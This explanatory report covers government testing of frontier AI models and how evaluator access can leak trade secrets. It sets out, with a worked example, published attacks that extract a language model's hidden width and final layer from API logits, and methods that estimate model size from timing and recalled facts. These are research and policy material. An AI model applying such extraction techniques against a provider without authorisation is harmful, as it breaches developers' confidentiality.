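# How government testing of AI models can leak trade secrets and capability information

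## How governments test AI models and what they get to see

In government testing of AI models, a public body runs its own experiments on a company's most capable AI systems. These systems are called frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The company that trains such a model and decides who may use it is its developer. Officials want to find out whether a model could help someone break into a hospital's computers or make a chemical weapon. They prefer to find out before the public can use the model, so they often test it before release, which is called pre-deployment testing.

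The government evaluator, the public body that tests the model, writes a set of tasks, such as finding the flaw in a piece of software. It gives the model each task many times, tries different prompts and tools to get the model's best work, and scores the results. The model usually stays on the developer's computers, and the evaluator sends it text through an interface. The developer therefore keeps the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it.

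The evaluator still learns how good the model is and where it is weak, perhaps weeks before any competitor does, and it may also learn something about how the developer built it. A rival company would pay for some of that knowledge. A trade ministry or an intelligence agency might want it for reasons that have little to do with safety.

### Who does the testing

The main civilian tester of AI models in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion into CAISI, which NIST (2025) described as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research. It has since been officially renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super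 Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name fits President Trump's September 2026 order that agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

CAISI's mission is wider than safety. On its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, it commits to leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also commits to assessing American and "adversary" systems and the state of international competition, and to working with the intelligence community on evaluations. It has already examined the Chinese model DeepSeek and judged it weak in accuracy, security and cost efficiency, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind,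 Microsoft and xAI models*. A developer that hands over a model for a biosecurity test is therefore giving it to a body whose job includes comparing American and foreign firms.

CAISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated their terms to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and they give regular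 feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI made no provision for telling the public about the tests.

CAISI has $10 million a year for this work, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and has had no permanent director since the summer. Former officials quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) said CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

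The British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its roughly 100 employees came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and they have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute publishes research and works with Britain's national security agencies. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report drew on two years of testing in fields that include cyber, chemistry and biology, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* puts the number of frontier models covered at more than 30. Developers take part voluntarily here too. For example,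 Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, announced a memorandum that extended Google DeepMind's cooperation to joint safety research. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

The European Union has gone further and given its tester, the European Commission's AI Office, legal power. Under the Commission's *Article 92*, the Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its developer complies with the AI Act or to investigate systemic risks. That power took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), the Office can demand documents and commission independent evaluations that extend to source code,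 and a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. An implementing regulation followed on 10 August. It covers the technical means by which developers must grant access, the selection of outside experts and the protection of confidential information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Using outside experts means that people beyond the Commission's own staff may see inside a model.

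### Executive Order 14409

Until mid-2026, American pre-deployment testing relied on CAISI's agreements. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, added a second channel and gave an intelligence agency the central role in it. The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its new model, Mythos, had formidable hacking abilities.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a process for running classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign communications intelligence, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. A developer can ask for that decision while the model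 is under development. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom the government and the developer choose together.

Officials could get access to a model up to a month before the partners, who may get it well before public release. Until the partners get access, officials could be almost the only people outside the company able to use it. The order makes this early access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, though how binding those requirements are is a separate question. It also states that it is not intended to create a licence or permit for new models.

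The agencies finished the framework by the August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported. Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed at the White House, whom Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited. They said the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, and leaves "state-of-the-art" undefined. They also said it limits employees' access during the review, places the models in high-security environments, calls for detailed logs of who uses them, and divides the review among various officials instead of giving it to one office. If the accounts are right that the government will store models, the weights themselves may in some cases be on government systems, but outsiders cannot tell without the text. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit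 models as close to release as possible, which would spare developers from exposing their earliest work.

The companies at the White House meeting accepted the arrangement, but much of the industry does not know which models it covers, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The NSA wants access to "all" models, according to a senior official quoted in DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

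Critics doubt that developers can really refuse testing. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, and later that month OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), a sharply critical think tank analysis, treats these events as proof that the scheme is voluntary in name only. They don't prove that, because neither step was taken under the order's testing provisions. But a company that fears the consequences of refusing is less able to negotiate what testers may see.

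### Three levels of access

How much an evaluator can learn depends heavily on the access the developer gives it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which combine access to the model with information about it. With black-box access (AL1), the evaluator sees only the model's outputs. Grey-box access (AL2) adds some internal quantities, and white-box access (AL3) in its fullest form covers everything, including the weights.

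| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the developer tells it |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send prompts and read outputs; query versions from different points in training; switch safety filters off | The standing instructions given to the model; sensitive topics in the training data; safety measures; assurances about internal tests |
| AL2, grey-box | Also see the probabilities behind each output, change how the model picks words, and train it further on the evaluator's data | Also tool configurations and the methods of internal tests |
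| AL3, white-box | Also inspect and alter the model's internal states, and work directly with its safety filters | Also the composition of training datasets, how the developer selected the data, full internal test reports and filter thresholds |

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to find the security hole in a program, and the model gets it wrong. With black-box access, the evaluator sees the answer and perhaps the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, though developers often hide or summarise it. The evaluator can also give the same task to a helpful-only model, a version without the training or filters that make the released model refuse harmful requests. This shows whether the released model failed because it lacked the ability or because of those safeguards.

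Grey-box access also lets the evaluator see numbers behind the model's outputs, such as logits and log-probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities, whose logarithms are the log-probabilities. If the first token of the right answer had a probability of 0.30, the evaluator would see a log-probability of about −1.2 and learn from one query that the model would start the right answer about three times in ten. Getting a decent estimate of that figure from outputs alone would take dozens of attempts.

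An evaluator with white-box access can look at the model's activations, the numbers that pass through its layers as it processes an input. The evaluator can train a detector on them to check whether the model is deliberately underperforming. A developer can offer much of this access through an interface that keeps the weights on its own servers.

In practice, access falls short of the top of the scale. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote, based on public information, that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. OpenAI and Anthropic had, however, given CAISI and UK AISI several versions of their safety filters, along with details of the safeguards' architecture and known weaknesses. Testers were often limited more by time than by access. UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose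 AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. The order's 30 days are about as long if they are calendar days. Deeper access makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability but exposes more of the developer's work, and most disputes about confidentiality in testing stem from this trade-off.

### Trade secrets and capability insights

A trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. One example is a developer's method of selecting and filtering training data, which Charnock and colleagues warn competitors could replicate if they learned the details. A capability insight is knowledge of what a model can do, how well and at what cost, which is useful to a rival or a state even if it reveals nothing about how the model was built. In July 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI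 jointly found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. Nobody could build Kimi K3 from that finding, but it would be useful to a defence ministry weighing the threat from Chinese hacking tools.

Trade secrets, which help someone build a model, can overlap with capability insights, which help someone make decisions. An unreleased model's test scores can be both if its developer guards them closely and a rival would gain by learning them. Much of that secrecy ends when the model is released, because any customer can then test it. The model's data recipe stays valuable until competitors work it out.

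Withholding a model's weights from evaluators only partly protects trade secrets and capability information. Evaluators still see the model's outputs, which can reveal some of how it was built. For instance, an evaluator may be able to infer some details of the model's size and architecture from log-probabilities. Much of the training recipe reaches evaluators, if at all, through documents and briefings, and withholding the weights does nothing to protect those. The test is meant to show the evaluator what the model can do, so a developer can only restrict who else learns the results.

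Testers can deduce from a model's outputs what the developer never told them, and someone may misuse or steal documents. The Congressional Research Service expects companies that join the new American framework to face more probing questions about architecture and training data, and it warns that sensitive model details held together in federal systems could attract attackers. Published findings reach everyone, though CAISI has stopped issuing public reports. Staff also take what they know to their next job or to the next company's model. Charnock and colleagues think such tacit knowledge could pass between developers by accident, but they consider leaks by outside evaluators unlikely overall. Officials also plan to share information within government. Other agencies already join CAISI's tests, and according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the White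 House planned to bring in three of CAISI's senior officials. Results can also cross borders. Britain and Australia agreed in May 2026 to share insights on AI capabilities and allowed for possible staff exchanges, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*. Whether the American framework would stop officials from sharing a developer's model with a foreign government was still an open question in October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

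## What queries reveal about a model's size and architecture

Queries can reveal a model's size even when the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. The logits from which a model picks each token follow a pattern that depends on its internal dimensions, so anyone who sees enough logits can measure one of those dimensions almost exactly. An outsider who sees only text can estimate the model's overall size from how many obscure factual questions it answers correctly, though the estimate may be wrong by a factor of three.

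Most language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a stack of layers. Three numbers roughly describe a transformer's size. The width, also called the hidden dimension, is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token at each layer. The depth is the number of layers. The parameter count is the total number of weights, and it largely determines how much memory the model needs. Developers of closed models usually keep all three secret.

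### How log-probabilities reveal the width

By the end of the last layer, the model has boiled down everything relevant to its next choice to a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is the width. Call this list *h*. The model then needs a logit for each token in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens. It multiplies *h* by a large table of weights, *W*, which has one row for each token and one column for each of the *d* numbers:

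*z = Wh*

Here *z* is the full list of logits. Each logit is a weighted sum of the same *d* numbers, where *d* is the model's width. If the width is 4,096, at most 4,096 of the 100,000 logits are independent values, and the rest can be calculated from those.

A toy model with four tokens and a width of two shows how a tester can exploit this. Suppose the rows of *W* are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1), and the tester sends three prompts.

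| Prompt | *h*, which the tester can't see | Logits, which the tester can see |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| B | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| C | (−1, 3) | −1, 3, 2, −5 |

The logits for C are exactly twice those for A minus those for B. The logits for any further prompt would also be some mix of those for A and B, because two numbers are enough to describe any *h*. The tester can conclude that the width is two without seeing *W* or *h*.

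To detect such combinations among thousands of prompts, the tester stacks the lists of logits into a matrix and computes its singular values, which measure how far the lists spread out in each independent direction. For the toy model, these values are about 8.03, 6.29 and 0, so there are two directions. In a real model, rounding leaves tiny values in place of the zeros, so the tester looks for a sudden drop. If the drop comes after the 4,096th value, the width is 4,096. To see the drop, the tester needs more than *d* prompts and the logits of more than *d* tokens for each prompt.

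Developers usually offer log-probabilities instead of logits, but that makes little difference. The model computes them by subtracting the same amount from every logit for a given prompt, so that the probabilities add up to one. For prompt A the amount is about 3.44, which turns 1, 2, 3, 0 into −2.44, −1.44, −0.44, −3.44. The differences between the tokens' values stay the same, so the calculation works as before once the tester subtracts each prompt's average.

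### The 2024 attacks on OpenAI's models

Two research teams independently published this method in March 2024. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) first tests it on six open models with known widths. For five of them, the measured width was off by at most one. For GPT-2 Small, the team measured 757 instead of 768, then found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

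Commercial models were harder because OpenAI showed customers only the five most likely tokens, far fewer than *d*. But it also let them set a logit bias, which makes chosen tokens more or less likely, for example to block unwanted words. The researchers boosted four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside the token that was already the most likely. They knew the size of the boost, so they could subtract it to work out how the four had originally compared with the top token, then repeat the process with the next four.

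With OpenAI's permission, the researchers measured the widths of five of its models. Measuring ada (1,024), babbage (2,048) and babbage-002 (1,536) cost $1 or $2 each. Measuring two versions of GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT at the time, cost $200 and $800 and took up to 40 million queries each. OpenAI confirmed all five widths but asked the researchers not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models.

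The researchers also copied the final layer, *W*, of ada for $4 and of babbage for $12. They could recover *W* only up to multiplication by an unknown *d*-by-*d* matrix, because many different pairs of *W* and *h* produce the same logits. They estimated that copying this layer of the GPT-3.5 models would cost $2,000 to $8,000, but they chose not to do it to protect the weights.

The method can't recover the rest of the model because it relies on *z* being a simple weighted sum of *h*, and the earlier layers contain nonlinear steps that break this relationship. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team answered "probably not" to the question of whether anyone could extend the attack to a whole model.

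Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, collected nearly 6,000 sets of outputs from a version of GPT-3.5 and estimated that such an attack would cost under $1,000. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, which pointed to a width in that range. The researchers nevertheless guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers tend to choose powers of two and corrupted outputs can only push the measured number up. If they were right, noise in the commercial service had inflated a normally near-exact measurement by about 12 percent. They had no inside confirmation, whereas Carlini's team knew the true width but had agreed to keep it secret.

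Finlayson and colleagues also found a way to detect changes to a model. The set of all logits a model can produce acts as a signature, because even slight further training of *W* changes it. If a model's logits change but its signature stays the same, the developer has probably changed the hidden instructions or retrained only part of the model. If the whole signature changes, the developer has probably retrained the whole model. A competitor could use this to learn how extensive an unannounced update was.

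### How developers restricted access

Before the papers came out, Google and OpenAI changed their interfaces to limit queries that combined a logit bias with log-probabilities. According to the Carlini team's post, the researchers had warned the companies in December 2023, and OpenAI made its change on 3 March 2024. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its models were not exposed to the attack.

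This increased the number of queries the attack needed but did not prevent it. Carlini and colleagues had already devised versions that need no log-probabilities. In these, the attacker adjusts the biases until the model outputs a different token and infers the scores from the size of the adjustment. The most efficient version took about four queries per score, compared with one query for every four scores in the original attack.

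OpenAI has since gone further with its reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Its reference page, *Create chat completion*, notes that the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. More specifically, a customer on its developer forum quotes an error message in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* stating that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities. Another customer dates the restriction to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*. An older model, GPT-4.1 nano, still accepted requests for the top 20 log-probabilities, according to a user in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*. Forum posts are weak evidence about the whole industry, but these are consistent with *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta,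 2025), which reports that by October 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still offered log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models.

The same paper examines whether someone could recover the final layer more completely than the 2024 attacks did. Most models rescale *h* just before the last multiplication, which puts it on the surface of a sphere. Multiplying by *W* stretches that sphere into an ellipse, so every set of logits lies on the ellipse, and its exact shape reveals more of *W*. Finlayson and colleagues recovered the ellipse of a tiny model with one million parameters. They estimated that the queries alone would cost over $150,000 for GPT-3.5 and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters. Fitting the ellipse for the larger model would then take thousands of years with their method and hardware.

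An attacker who wants only the width can still find it under tighter restrictions. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, assumed that a customer sees only the log-probability of the token the model wrote and can't set a bias. Their attack, NightVision, sends up to 20,000 prompts that mix scripts, emoji and Braille. The model's predictions for such text are spread over many tokens, so it writes a different one almost every time. By sending each prompt up to a million times, the attacker collects log-probabilities for the same few thousand tokens under most of the prompts. The singular values then reveal the width as before.

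The researchers tried this on 32 open models, and their width estimates were off by 23 percent on average. They got the width exactly right for four models and came within 10 percent for 12. A typical attack used about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million. That is 12 to 190 times as much as the 2024 attack would have cost. None of the models had more than 30 billion parameters or a width above 4,096, so the results may not carry over to frontier models. A customer also couldn't get the one number NightVision needs from an OpenAI reasoning model that returns no log-probabilities.

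### Why the width doesn't determine the parameter count

Knowing the width narrows down a model's size much less than one might expect. Ellis and colleagues give a formula for the parameter count of a common type of transformer. With typical proportions, it comes to roughly

*P* ≈ 2*Vd* + 13*Ld*²

where *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and *L* is the number of layers. The first term covers the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back. The second covers the layers. In each layer, 2.5 of the 13 units of *d*² belong to the attention mechanism, which lets the model relate tokens to one another, and the other 10.5 belong to the feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

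In a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, the input and output embeddings together have about 1 billion parameters, and each layer adds about 0.22 billion. With 32 layers, the model has about 8 billion parameters, but a model of the same width could have far more or far fewer, depending on its number of layers.

| Layers | Feed-forward networks per layer | Total parameters | Parameters in use for each token |
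|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 4.5 billion | 4.5 billion |
| 32 | 1 | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| 64 | 1 | 15 billion | 15 billion |
| 32 | 64, of which the model uses 2 at a time | 363 billion | 14 billion |

The last row describes a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains many feed-forward networks, called experts, and the model sends each token through only a few of them. This lets a developer add a lot of capacity with little extra computation per token. Models of the same width can therefore differ in total size by a factor of 80.

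Finlayson and colleagues faced this problem with GPT-3.5, whose width they estimated at 4,096. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, so the researchers thought GPT-3.5 probably used about that many for each token. They cautioned that the total could be much higher if GPT-3.5 was a mixture-of-experts model.

### Estimating size without log-probabilities

An outsider can also learn about a model's size from how fast it responds. When a model writes, its chips have to read all the weights in use from memory for each new token. If a server can read 25 terabytes per second and the model writes 100 tokens per second, the server can read at most 250 gigabytes per token. If each weight takes up one byte, the model uses at most 250 billion weights for each token.

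However, an outsider has to guess most of these figures. If the developer has compressed each weight to half a byte, the limit doubles to 500 billion. Developers can also have a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check in a single pass. If the large model accepts three tokens per pass on average, the original limit triples to 750 billion. Serving many customers at once slows each reply, which makes a model look bigger than it is. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, puts the uncertainty of estimates from speed and price at a factor of two or more.

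NightVision uses a different delay, the time a model takes to read a long prompt before it starts to reply. For very long prompts, the model spends most of this time on attention, which takes work proportional to the depth, the width and the square of the prompt's length. An attacker who knows the width can time prompts of several lengths and solve for the depth, then use both to calculate the parameter count. This takes only about 10 million tokens. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, Ellis and colleagues' estimates of depth and parameter count were each off by about 50 percent on average, even when they started from the correct width. Some estimates were much closer, such as one Qwen model's parameter count, which was off by 14 percent. But the researchers calibrated their timings on models running on a known set-up and did not test the method across varied serving environments.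 A commercial customer rarely knows what hardware a model is running on.

Other clues mostly concern how a developer runs a model:

- **Tokenisation.** The number of tokens on a customer's bill shows how the model splits text. If two models split thousands of unusual strings in the same way, they probably share a tokeniser, the component that does the splitting, which may point to a common origin. But the vocabulary adds little to a large model's size. Ellis and colleagues found that it typically shifted their estimates by less than 2 percent.
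- **Context limits.** Developers usually publish the longest input a model accepts. This figure alone doesn't reveal the model's size, but the way response times grow with the input can. If doubling a very long prompt only doubles the delay, the model may be using a cheaper form of attention than the standard one.
- **Caching.** A prompt that gets a faster reply the second time has probably left intermediate results in the developer's memory. By varying the start of the prompt and the wait between attempts, a customer can learn what the developer stores and for how long.
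- **Routing.** If replies to similar questions fall into a fast group and a slow group, the developer may be sending some of them to a smaller model. Identical queries can also produce slightly different scores. Finlayson and colleagues saw this at OpenAI and suggested that copies of the model were running on different hardware.

An outsider can also estimate a model's size from how many facts it can recall. A model can't work out the year an obscure museum opened the way it can work out a sum. It must have stored the year in its weights, and storing more facts takes more weights. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, from widely known facts to the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. He put them to 93 open models ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. On average, a tenfold increase in size raised the score by about 16 percentage points.

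Inverting this relationship gives an estimate of any closed model's size from its text alone. When Li tested the method on open models, 72 percent of the estimates were within a factor of two of the true size. He estimated 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, with a 90 percent range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, and 3.5 trillion for Claude Fable 5, with a range of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. These ranges may be too narrow, because only two of the open models he used for calibration had more than about a trillion parameters.

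The estimates also depend on how readily a model declines to answer when unsure. A tenfold difference in size corresponds to only 16 points, so a model looks half as big if it declines another 5 percent of the questions and would have answered those correctly. Li's estimate for Claude Opus fell from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, but the later version refused far more often, so he doesn't conclude that the model shrank.

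Li found that in mixture-of-experts models, knowledge scores followed the total number of parameters more closely than the number in use for each token. Writing speed, by contrast, depends on the number in use. Someone with good estimates of both numbers could work out roughly what share of the model is active at a time, which is an important design choice. But current estimates of each can be off by a factor of two or three, so they would give only a vague answer.

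### What evaluators can see that customers can't

An evaluator can learn more about a model's size and architecture than a paying customer mainly if it can see log-probabilities, which come with grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator could use them to work out a model's width. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) also places logits and the raw chain of thought at the grey-box level. The report, which Google supported, covers independent evaluators but not government regulators, though the mathematics for working out width is the same for both.

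If the interface returns scores for the whole vocabulary, an evaluator could later find the model's width from the saved records of an ordinary test, without sending any suspicious queries. Every token the model writes comes with its own list of scores, so a test in which a model with a width of 10,000 writes 15,000 tokens would normally produce enough data. If the interface returns only the top 20 scores, this method fails, and the evaluator would need a logit bias or something like NightVision. A typical NightVision attack takes around ten billion requests, or nearly 4,000 a second throughout a 30-day review, and a developer would notice that.

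Higher rate limits help with the cheaper methods, such as estimating a model's size from its response times. Charnock and colleagues point out that the limits on public access can prevent testers from collecting enough data for statistically sound results. An evaluator who gets a higher limit for that reason can also take more timings. Those timings will be less noisy if no one else is using the servers. But a developer may not yet have tuned an unreleased model for speed, which would make it look bigger than it is.

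Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to keep access to a fixed version of a model so that they can repeat their tests. Customers often can't tell whether a developer has changed a model between two measurements. An evaluator with several fixed versions and full log-probabilities could compare their signatures to see which share a final layer. A helpful-only version might also improve an estimate of the model's size based on its factual knowledge, though probably not by much, because it may be just as likely to answer that it doesn't recognize a person's name.

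Log-probabilities can also expose text the tester never saw. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows that the scores of about *d* tokens contain all the information in *h*, which helps researchers reconstruct a hidden prompt. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that even the top 20 logits allowed better-than-chance predictions about input features the query hadn't asked about. A customer might use such methods to uncover a developer's standing instructions. Evaluators would gain less, since they receive those instructions even at the lowest level of access in Charnock and colleagues' scheme.

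Academic and company researchers carried out all of these demonstrations, and none involved a government evaluator. The US government sponsored NightVision, at least in part. That sponsorship makes the technique harder to dismiss as purely academic, but it isn't evidence that any tester has used it on a developer's model.

### How much a rival would gain

A model's width is the only detail that clearly requires grey-box access to infer, at least for models that offer customers no log-probabilities, and it is among the least useful to a competitor. Competent developers already know which widths work well at a given scale, and they can find many examples in open models. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that knowing the width wouldn't improve a competitor's model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences even from copying the whole final layer, though they worried that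 it could assist later attacks.

Hurel and colleagues see a more serious risk. They warn that query access could allow "capability reconstruction", in which someone learns enough about a developer's training methods and data to build a similar model. One of their examples is the 2024 attack by Carlini's team, but that attack recovered only a width and one layer, and nothing about training methods or data. Distillation is a better option for a competitor who wants to imitate a model, because it needs only text.

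The total parameter count is more useful to competitors. If a new model is much better than its predecessor and five times bigger, they can infer that they may need more chips to catch up. If it is much better but the same size, the developer has probably found better data or training methods, and competitors know to look for those. The number of parameters used for each token helps a competitor work out what the model costs to run and how far its developer could cut prices. A government could use both figures to estimate how many advanced chips a foreign company would need to train and serve a similar model.

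Grey-box access adds little precision to either figure. Knowing the exact width doesn't reveal the depth or the number of experts, so the evaluator still has to rely on speed and factual knowledge, which customers can also measure. The evaluator's main advantage is earlier access, since an official with only black-box access could put Li's questions to a model weeks before the public can. A competitor who learned that early that the next model was several times bigger than the last could order chips or change its own release plans before the public knew the model existed.

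## What outputs and test records reveal about training

Evaluators keep detailed test records, and anyone who reads them can learn something about how the developer trained the model. A model's knowledge cut-off is easy to find, but it is very hard to show that a particular document was in the training data. The records also contain a frontier model's attempts at hard problems, which a competitor could use to train its own model. An ordinary set of test transcripts is probably too small to help much, though raw chains of thought may be useful in far smaller numbers.

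### What evaluators and developers each record

Testing software normally keeps a detailed record of each run. Inspect, an open-source tool built by UK AISI, logs the prompts, the model's replies, its tool calls, the scores and the number of tokens used. A tool call is a request by the model to do something outside the conversation, such as run a command on a test computer. In a hacking task, the model might list the files on a server, read one, write a program to attack the server, see the attack fail and try again. The log records every step, and there can be a hundred of them. It can also include the model's raw chain of thought if the developer supplies it.

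| Part of the record | What a reader could do with it |
|---|---|
| Prompts and scoring instructions | See which dangers the government is testing for; train a model to pass the test |
| Transcripts, including tool calls | Study how the model solves hard problems; train another model to imitate it |
| Scores | Compare the model with its rivals; pick out the successful transcripts |
| Token counts | Estimate what the model costs to run on a given task |
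| Raw chains of thought | Look for signs of the training method; train another model to reason in the same way |

The developer usually runs the model on its own servers, so it can keep its own logs of the account, time and network address of each request, and often the text too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives two examples of what a developer can learn from such logs. The company says it traced supposedly anonymous accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. It also noticed when another Chinese company, MiniMax, moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

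A developer could monitor government testers even more easily, because it issued their accounts. It might see that officials had spent a week testing the model on attacks against power grids, and it would have their questions. If those questions later entered its training data, even by accident, its next model would score higher on the test without being any more capable. Evaluators and developers therefore both have secrets to protect from each other.

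### What answers reveal about training data

An evaluator can estimate a model's knowledge cut-off, the date at which its training data ends, by asking about events from successive months with web search turned off. If the model answers 80 percent of questions about January correctly, 75 percent about February, 40 percent about March and 10 percent about April, its data probably ends around March. The estimate tends to be too early, because people keep writing about an event for months and a model trained soon afterwards misses most of that text.

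Developers often publish a model's training-data cut-off when they release it, so the information is mainly valuable before then. If an unreleased model has the same cut-off as its predecessor but does much better on hard tasks, the developer may have improved an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, which a competitor would want to know. But the developer could also have trained a new model on an old dataset.

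Membership inference is an attempt to work out whether a particular text was in the training data. Training makes a model better at predicting the texts it has seen, so an evaluator who can see the log-probability of each token can average them over a passage. If the average is −1.8 for one newspaper article and −2.4 for similar articles published after the cut-off, the model may have trained on the first one. But that article may simply be easier to predict because it is full of stock phrases.

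*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested several of these methods on open models whose training data was public. Most barely beat random guessing. The models had seen most texts only about once among a vast number of others, and texts outside the training data often overlapped heavily with texts inside it. Some earlier studies had reported better results because they compared older texts with newer ones, so their tests partly detected the texts' dates.

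A weak test is nearly useless when few of the texts it checks were in the training data. For example, an evaluator might check 1,000 passages, of which 100 were in the data. If the test flags 8 percent of those 100 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 900, it produces 8 correct flags and 45 false ones. A flagged passage then has only a 15 percent chance of having been in the data, compared with 10 percent for a passage picked at random.

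Recitation is much better evidence, because a model that can continue an obscure document word for word for several paragraphs was almost certainly trained on it. Hurel and colleagues cite work in which researchers recovered parts of the training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. However, models recite only a small part of their training data, often texts that appeared in it many times. An evaluator can use recitation to check whether a model was trained on the test questions, and a copyright holder might also find it useful. A competitor would gain less, because it wants to know how the developer mixed and filtered its data, and it can learn little about that from a handful of recited documents.

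It is also hard to tell from outputs alone whether a developer trained its model on the outputs of another company's model. The most obvious sign is a model that identifies itself as the other company's. DeepSeek's V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT after its release in December 2024, as TechCrunch reported at the time. But the web contains a lot of text that ChatGPT wrote, and a model can learn the name from that text even if its developer never queried ChatGPT.

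Shared mistakes alone are not convincing evidence that one model was trained on another's outputs, because models often make the same mistakes for other reasons. Developers train on much of the same public text, and some wrong answers are more plausible than others. On a multiple-choice question with three wrong answers, two models that both err at random will choose the same wrong answer a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that on one leaderboard, models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. To make a convincing case, an evaluator would need to find errors or odd phrases that the two models share and that are rare in every other model, and preferably have the developer's access logs as well.

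### What transcripts reveal about training methods

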